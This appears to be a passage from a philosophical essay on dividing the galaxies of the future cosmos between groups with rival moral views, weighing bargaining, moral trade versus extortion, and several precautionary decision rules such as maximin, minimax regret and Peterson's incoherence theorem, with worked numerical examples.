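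His argument about keeping agreements may also matter less in the far future. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) suggests that superintelligent AI could make iron-clad contracts possible. If neither group could break a deal, an unfair deal would no longer be unstable, so the stronger group would have less reason to worry about whether the weaker one accepted it freely.

### Moral trade and extortion

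Forethought is hopeful about "moral trade", in which people exchange things partly to make the world better by their own standards. Someone who cares about recycling might stop littering if a neighbour who hates litter starts to recycle. On a larger scale, people with common-sense values might turn the Milky Way into their utopia while total utilitarians settle every other reachable galaxy. Each group could get nearly everything it wanted, because people with common-sense values have little use for distant galaxies.

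The gains shrink when both groups keep wanting more galaxies and don't care how soon they get them, as in the examples above. They could still benefit from using the same resources for both purposes, for instance by creating people who are both blissful and wise. But the best use of a galaxy on one view probably differs greatly from the best use on the other. Forethought adds that similar views may offer less scope for trade than very different ones. Two groups who worship different gods can't both dedicate the same temple solely to their own god, but either might make a deal with an environmentalist.

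When there is little to gain from trade, each group's starting share matters more. Forethought roughly guesses that if 1 per cent of people had altruistic preferences, they might make up about 10 per cent of those who always want more resources. People who hold the correct moral view would be only some of these altruists.

Threats could outweigh the benefits of trade. In Forethought's example, someone who does not care about animals threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless an animal lover hands over resources. If bads count for much more than goods, carrying out such threats with even a small fraction of the world's resources could destroy most of the future's value. People with the correct moral view may also be less willing to make threats, and so might lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat. Forethought doubts that every group would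 accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats.

A threat can be hard to tell from a trade. Suppose A's supporters start with 80 galaxies and B's with 20, and B's supporters plan to torture people in theirs. If a galaxy under A is worth 1 to A's supporters, each of those 20 is worth −3 to them. B's supporters could give up torture, which would raise the value of a galaxy under B to 0 for A's supporters and lower it by a tenth for themselves. If B's supporters have a right to torture until someone compensates them for stopping, then under the Nash bargaining solution they stop in return for about 31 more galaxies. A's supporters end up with 49 galaxies and B's with 51, and both groups prefer this to the starting point. If the law already forbids torture, B's supporters have nothing to offer in exchange, and the division stays at 80 and 20.

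In the first case, B's supporters could call the deal a moral trade, while A's could call it extortion. Forethought observes that the victim of a threat will probably think the world is worse than if the person making the threat had never existed. That test has its own baseline, a world without the other party. By this test, A's supporters would have a grievance even against peaceful rivals, because without those rivals they would have had all 100 galaxies.

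Forethought also warns that the result depends heavily on how much power each party has, what would happen without an agreement, and when the bargaining takes place. People today might be satisfied with goods such as health and comfort, and so might give up distant galaxies for little in return. Once they were extremely rich, extra galaxies might be the main thing they still wanted, which would make them much harder to satisfy. A long wait could therefore make agreement harder to reach, even if it made people wiser.

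Bargaining cannot supply a baseline because it already requires one. If the groups negotiated over the disagreement point itself, they would need to know what happened if those talks failed. Bargaining can still make the choice of baseline less important. With equal weights and the simple values in the table, changing one group's starting position by 10 galaxies moves the final division by only five, provided there is still something to gain from a deal. Raising both groups' starting positions by the same amount doesn't change the division, so the groups would need to agree only on the difference between those positions.

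## Can precaution guide the choice without a baseline?

A decision maker could judge each option only by how badly it might end, which requires no neutral starting point. In the running example, the worst outcome is 0 for excluding B, −100 for including it and −297 for deferring. These figures describe the final state of the cosmos, so they don't depend on which option counts as doing nothing. Philosophers and economists have proposed several precautionary rules that work this way. None of them wrote about dividing galaxies, so the applications below are inferences.

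### Steel's adjustable rule

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), Steel divides any precautionary rule into a harm condition, a knowledge condition and a recommended precaution, which he calls the "tripod". Filling in the three parts gives one version of the principle. A strict version might require governments to ban any activity that could cause irreversible harm. A milder one might apply only when there is some scientific evidence of irreversible harm, and require people to switch to a feasible alternative if one exists.

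Steel requires a precaution to be proportional to the threat, and he turns this vague idea into two tests. The consistency test requires that the version of the precautionary principle used to justify a precaution not also forbid it. The efficiency test favors the cheaper of the precautions that pass the first test. Steel also holds that uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction against serious threats, which rules out any version that lets people keep waiting for more research.

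Steel uses consistency to answer the charge that precaution defeats itself, and he finds the usual answers inadequate. One is to ignore threats with too little evidence, but there may be enough evidence for a precaution's side effects too. Another is to consider only the danger at hand, as when a surgeon prescribes antibiotics to prevent infection and disregards the risk of breeding resistant bacteria. Steel sees no justification for leaving out a plausible and serious harm. He also rejects the argument that the duty not to do harm outweighs the duty to help. Regulation is a government action, so that argument would count against regulating.

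Suppose a rule forbids any option with a plausible outcome at or below some threshold. The table shows which options the rule permits, depending on the threshold and on whether a failed wait counts as plausible under the knowledge condition.

| Harm threshold | Permitted if a failed wait is plausible | Permitted if a failed wait is implausible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Deferral |
| −50 | Exclusion | Exclusion and deferral |
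| −200 | Exclusion and inclusion | All three |
| −300 | All three | All three |

The earlier Rule 1, which sets the threshold at 0 and counts a failed wait as plausible, fails the consistency test because it forbids every option. Several other versions of the rule pass the test but disagree about which options to permit. If the threshold is −200, the rule forbids only deferral, but if the threshold stays at 0 and a failed wait is considered implausible, it permits only deferral.

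Efficiency doesn't resolve this. If exclusion and inclusion both pass, the decision maker should choose the one with smaller drawbacks, which depends on how likely the scenarios are. Steel's warning against continual delay gives little reason to reject deferral, because he was concerned with threats such as pollution, which can do damage while regulators wait, and waiting does little harm to an empty galaxy.

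### Are the adjustments principled?

Steel says that the details of each case should guide the choice of conditions. He argues for precaution from history. According to Boyer-Kassem's (2019) review of his book, Steel claims that governments have often responded to environmental problems after long and harmful delays, while rushed regulation that did serious harm has been relatively rare. A rule that favours precaution would correct this imbalance.

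Boyer-Kassem finds Steel's book convincing overall, but thinks the historical record supports a narrower principle than the one it defends. The record concerns health and environmental policy, where there was a plausible way for an activity to cause a catastrophe, whereas Steel also discusses pre-emptive war and riding a motorcycle without a helmet. Boyer-Kassem adds that Steel offers a family of rules, and that applying them requires value judgments.

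The gap is much wider for allocating galaxies. A similar historical argument would have to show whether societies more often err by suppressing good value systems or by tolerating monstrous ones. People have persecuted minorities whose views later generations adopted, and have underestimated murderous movements until it was too late to stop them. It is hard to say which mistake has done more damage, and neither has happened on the scale of a galaxy.

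The word "catastrophe" leaves further room for judgment. One reviewer complained that Steel's book treats climate change as a possible catastrophe, but not a carbon tax that would cut world output by 1 to 3.5 per cent by 2050, and that it doesn't explain how to compare catastrophes of different kinds. Both of Steel's judgments seem reasonable. But people dividing the cosmos would disagree about such comparisons, such as whether losing the best possible future is as catastrophic as creating a terrible one.

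Holm (2019), in *Deciding in the Dark*, considers Steel's account for synthetic biology, where regulators may know very little about the consequences of their choices. Holm thinks it is a strong response to the charge of incoherence, but worries that similar problems may recur within it. The table suggests one way this could happen. Consistency prevents a rule from forbidding its own precaution, but two groups could still adopt different rules that forbid each other's precautions.

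A decision maker could limit this freedom by fixing the conditions before working out which option those conditions support. The most natural harm condition might be that an outcome is worse than an empty cosmos. If waiting could plausibly fail, that condition permits only exclusion. But it makes the empty cosmos a baseline, and people disagree about whether an empty cosmos is neutral.

### Maximin and regret

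Maximin needs no threshold, because it simply picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the running example it picks exclusion.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) made a restricted form of maximin the core of precaution. According to Steel, this rule applies only when four conditions hold: nobody knows anything about the probabilities, the precaution is certain to prevent catastrophe, taking it sacrifices very little, and every alternative might end in catastrophe. Excluding B fails the third condition because it would waste every galaxy in scenario 2.

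Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions make the choice easy. Many rules would recommend a precaution that required little sacrifice and was certain to work, so their agreement about such cases gives little guidance when precautions require large sacrifices or might fail. The objection is fair, and choosing between value systems is one of the harder cases.

Without Gardiner's conditions, maximin still gives an answer, but the answer can change easily. Suppose a galaxy under A is worth −3 in scenario 2, instead of the 0 assumed so far, making it as bad as a galaxy under B in scenario 1. Excluding B would then yield −300 in scenario 2, and a failed wait would yield −297 in either scenario. An equal split would yield −100 in both, so inclusion would be the maximin choice. The choice switches to inclusion once a galaxy under A is worth less than −1 in scenario 2.

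Maximin also ignores how likely the scenarios are. If there were only one chance in a million that A was this bad, inclusion would still be the maximin choice unless a knowledge condition ruled the possibility out. If a permanently empty cosmos were an option worth 0 in every scenario, maximin would rank it above any settlement that might turn out to be worth less than 0, however promising that settlement looked.

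Other writers have associated precaution with minimax regret. This rule measures how far each option falls short of the best available result in each scenario, and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Steel points out that it can conflict with maximin, so precaution cannot mean both. In the original example, the largest shortfalls are 99 for exclusion, 200 for inclusion and 397 for deferral, so minimax regret picks exclusion, as maximin does. If a galaxy under B were worth +10 in scenario 2, the largest shortfalls would be 990 for exclusion, 490 for inclusion and 500 for deferral. Minimax regret would then pick inclusion, while maximin would still pick exclusion.

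Minimax regret needs no chosen baseline, because the standard in each scenario is whichever option does best there. It gives weight to the loss of a great good, which maximin does not. But someone has to decide which options to compare, and adding one can raise the standard for the others.

### Comparing value across moral views

Judging final outcomes removes the baseline but raises the difficulty of comparing outcomes across moral views. Scenarios 1 and 2 differ in which view is right, so ranking −300 in scenario 2 below −100 in scenario 1, as maximin does, compares values from two different views. The example has assumed that both views use the same scale.

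Suppose a galaxy under A is again worth −3 in scenario 2, but one unit of value in scenario 2 equals k units in scenario 1. In scenario 1's units, the worst outcome of excluding B is then −300k, and the worst outcome of including B is −100 for any k up to 1. Maximin therefore requires excluding B if k is below one third and including it if k is above one third. We could not determine k by learning more about the galaxies themselves.

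The views must also share a zero. If the moral view in scenario 2 rates every outcome 500 lower than in the original values, the differences between options in that scenario stay the same. But the worst outcomes become −500 for exclusion, −450 for inclusion and −500 for deferral, so maximin switches from exclusion to inclusion. The choice of zero affects the answer much as the choice of baseline did.

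Maximin requires less information than averaging, because we only have to identify which of the worst outcomes is least bad, not how much worse one outcome is than another. This may sometimes be easy, since many people would agree that a galaxy full of torture is worse than one full of dull lives, whatever moral theory they hold. But someone who considered blasphemy worse than torture might rank the worst outcomes differently, and that person's views would be among those in dispute.

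A decision maker might refuse to make such comparisons. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, describes rules that permit only the options that at least one acceptable ranking puts first. In one example, the first ranking puts X above Y and Y above Z, and the second reverses the order. These rules permit X and Z but forbid Y, which neither ranking puts first.

Suppose X gives every galaxy to A, Y splits them equally, and Z gives every galaxy to B. A's supporters would rank the options X, Y, Z, and B's supporters would rank them Z, Y, X. If both rankings are acceptable, the rule permits giving everything to A or to B but forbids the equal split. Refusing to compare the two moral views would therefore be a poor form of precaution.

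### Avoiding unpleasant surprises

All these rules rely on a list of possible outcomes, and the list may be incomplete. Simon Grant and John Quiggin (2013) argued that precaution is useful in this situation. When people understand one option well and another depends heavily on unknowns, an analysis of the known risks may make the less familiar option look better than it is. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, turn this idea into a formal condition.

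They give each possible state of the world, s, a "degree of membership", μ(s), between 0 and 1, for how far the decision maker counts it as a possibility. Unlike probabilities, these numbers need not add up to 1. A residual state, r, stands for whatever nobody has thought of. Let e be the option that looks better in the known states, f the safer option, and w(x, s) the value of option x in state s.

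The decision maker does not know what e and f would be worth in the residual state, but may be able to say that f would do better there by at least δ. If the decision maker adds up the values of each option, weighted by membership, precaution favours f when

μ(r) × δ ≥ Σ μ(s)[w(e, s) − w(f, s)].

The left side is the safer option's minimum advantage if there is a surprise, and the right side is what that option gives up in the known states. Option f counts as the safe option only if δ is not negative, meaning that f does at least as well as e in every surprise the decision maker allows for.

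It is hard to find an allocation of the cosmos that meets this condition. With equal weights on the two scenarios, excluding B has a total value of 100 and including B has a total value of −50, so exclusion is e and inclusion is f. Under inclusion, an unforeseen flaw in A would ruin only half of the galaxies, but so would an unforeseen flaw in B, which would do no damage if B were excluded. Since inclusion would do worse than exclusion in some surprises, δ is negative. While the wait holds, deferral avoids surprises about how A and B would use their galaxies, but it allows surprises about who might break the wait and how people's values might change.

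Dominitz and Manski also give a version based on regret. Suppose the two known scenarios each have a membership of 1 and the residual state has a membership of 0.5. Suppose also that in the residual state, either exclusion or inclusion could be 500 worse than the other. The largest weighted regret is then 250 (0.5 × 500) for both options, so the rule ranks them equally. Allowing for surprises gives no guidance if they could be equally bad for either option.

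The condition is more useful for comparing two forms of the same division. Suppose people could divide the star systems nearest the Earth either permanently or with a right to revise the division later, and keeping that right lowers the value by 2 units in each scenario. If the scenarios have a membership of 1 and the residual state has a membership of 0.1, the revisable division is preferable as long as it would be at least 40 units better after any surprise. This assumes that nobody would misuse the right to revise. If a future tyrant could use it to take everything, the revisable division would no longer be the safe option.

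Dominitz and Manski also try weighting maximin by membership, but find that it works poorly. If every outcome has a positive value, weighting gives an impossible state a score of 0, which is lower than the score of any possible state. Every option then has the same worst score, so maximin cannot rank them.

### Does precaution conflict with rational choice?

Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, argues that no version of the principle can reasonably guide decisions that might have fatal outcomes. He supports this with two theorems, each showing that precaution conflicts with other conditions a good decision rule should satisfy.

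The more powerful theorem begins with a weak precautionary condition. If two options might lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, people should prefer the one less likely to do so, provided that the outcomes are not negligibly unlikely and the difference in likelihood is large enough. "Fatal" simply means worse than some cut-off. As Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, explains, Peterson then combines this condition with three others:

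- Dominance: if one option does at least as well as another in every state of the world, people do not prefer the other.
- Total order: people can rank any two options, and anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.
- The Archimedean condition: if a good nonfatal outcome becomes less likely and a worse nonfatal outcome becomes more likely, some non-negligible reduction in the likelihood of a fatal outcome would exactly make up for it.

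Peterson proves that nobody can satisfy all four conditions. The main conflict is between precaution and the Archimedean condition, which requires people to accept some trade-offs between fatal and ordinary outcomes.

Suppose, with invented figures, that there are two ways to enforce a wait, each of which could end at 99, 50 or −297. Plan X has a 2 per cent chance of −297, an 88 per cent chance of 50 and a 10 per cent chance of 99. Plan Y has a 5 per cent chance of −297, a 5 per cent chance of 50 and a 90 per cent chance of 99. X averages about 48 and Y about 77. If a difference of three percentage points in the chance of −297 is large enough to matter, Peterson's precautionary condition requires people to choose X and forbids them to accept Y's greater risk in exchange for its much better chance of ending well.

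Boyer-Kassem accepts that the proof is valid but rejects some of its premises. He argues that the Archimedean condition contradicts the basic idea of precaution, which is that some outcomes are too bad for ordinary benefits to outweigh. People who hold this view have no reason to accept the condition, so they are not incoherent when they violate it. He also argues that the theorem requires a complete list of possible outcomes, whereas precaution may matter most when nobody has one. For example, the damage that chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer came as a surprise.

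He adds that Peterson's precautionary condition depends only on the most likely fatal outcome of each option. In his example, a team must repair a leak at a nuclear power plant. Suppose one method would kill the team if any of ten faults were present, each with a 3 per cent chance. The other would kill them if one other fault were present, with a 10 per cent chance. If only one fault can be present, the total risk is 30 per cent for the first method and 10 per cent for the second. But under Peterson's condition, the team would compare 3 per cent with 10 per cent and choose the first method. Counting the ten faults as one would reverse the choice, though the danger would be the same.

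In *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, Peterson (2017) replied that the theorem requires only that it be possible to rank outcomes by likelihood and desirability, perhaps after learning more, and not that the decision maker know every outcome. He conceded that the intuition behind the Archimedean condition conflicts with precaution, but suggested extending the theorem to outcomes that people cannot compare.

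Boyer-Kassem (2017) replied in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*, granting the point about likelihoods but arguing that some outcomes might remain incomparable however much people learned. He concluded that the theorem shows where precaution departs from cost-benefit analysis, and that choosing between them is a question of values. He also doubted that the theorem could be extended as Peterson had suggested.

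Stewart later extended it with a version that does not assume people can compare every pair of options and that drops dominance altogether. This version also weakens the Archimedean condition, requiring only that there be at least one trade-off in which someone may choose the option that is substantially more likely to end in catastrophe. The choice between Plans X and Y would be one example. Defenders of Peterson's precautionary condition therefore cannot avoid the conflict just by saying that catastrophes are incommensurable with ordinary goods. They must reject every such trade-off, even if the riskier plan would almost certainly produce a wonderful future.

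Defenders of precaution who want to allow some trade-offs face further problems. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, considers a rule that ignores small differences in catastrophic risk. Given some other assumptions, people who follow it may prefer X to Y and Y to Z without preferring X to Z. A rule that ignores catastrophic risks below a threshold avoids this problem, but people who follow it cannot assess policies separately and then combine the results. They would have to evaluate all the decisions they might ever make at once, so an authority could not decide what happens to one group of galaxies without considering all the others. These results do not apply when people know nothing about which outcomes are more likely.

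None of these theorems depends on a baseline. Their conditions concern outcomes and likelihoods, not the status quo, inaction or the burden of proof. The conflict between precaution and trade-offs would remain even if everyone agreed on a neutral baseline for the cosmos, and it would also arise for pesticides. A baseline could matter only if someone used it to define which outcomes are fatal, for example by counting any large loss from the status quo as fatal.

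### Weighing all the risks

Sunstein would replace the strong precautionary principle with an approach that considers the risks of every option, including inaction and the precautions themselves. One way is to compare average outcomes. Let p be the probability of scenario 1 and q the probability that deferral fails and the wrong side then seizes the galaxies. The average outcome is 100p for exclusion, 50 − 150p for inclusion and 99 − 99q − 297pq for deferral.

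This comparison needs no baseline. Subtracting the value of a baseline b in each scenario would lower every option's average by the same amount, the average value of b, so the ranking would not change. The choice of baseline does change the verdicts of the earlier rule against falling 50 or more below it.

The choice of baseline matters again if the decision maker gives extra weight to losses from it. When p is 20 per cent, inclusion and exclusion both average 20. Suppose losses count double. If the baseline is exclusion, including B risks a loss of 200 in scenario 1 for a gain of 50 in scenario 2, which averages −80 + 40 = −40. If the baseline is inclusion, excluding B offers a gain of 200 in scenario 1 and a loss of 50 in scenario 2, which averages 40 − 80 = −40. Switching therefore looks worse than staying put under either baseline. A cautious decision maker can avoid this by giving extra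 weight to evils in the final outcome, such as suffering, instead of to losses from a baseline.

Weighing the risks also requires probabilities, and people may only be able to give ranges. Stewart discusses the philosopher Isaac Levi's approach, which first keeps every option that has the highest average for at least one acceptable set of probabilities. A second rule, possibly a cautious one, then chooses among those. If p is between 40 and 60 per cent and q is at most 10 per cent, only deferral survives the first step. If p could be anywhere from 10 to 90 per cent and q anywhere up to 60 per cent, all three options survive, and maximin would then pick exclusion. Under this approach, precaution has a role only when the evidence is too weak to settle the matter.

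A full assessment would have to cover much more than p and q. Guards might abuse their power, excluded groups might fight back, and a poor constitution might become permanent. Leaving out any of these risks could repeat the selective attention that Sunstein criticises in supporters of precaution.

The assessment would also need a common moral scale. If one unit of value in scenario 2 is worth k units in scenario 1, including B gains 50k in scenario 2 and loses 200 in scenario 1. Inclusion then has the higher average only if p is below k/(k + 4). That threshold is 20 per cent when k is 1, about 71 per cent when k is 10 and about 2 per cent when k is 0.1. Two people who agreed on every probability could therefore still disagree about whether to include B, and B's supporters would have reason to favour a high k while A's supporters would have reason to favour a low one.
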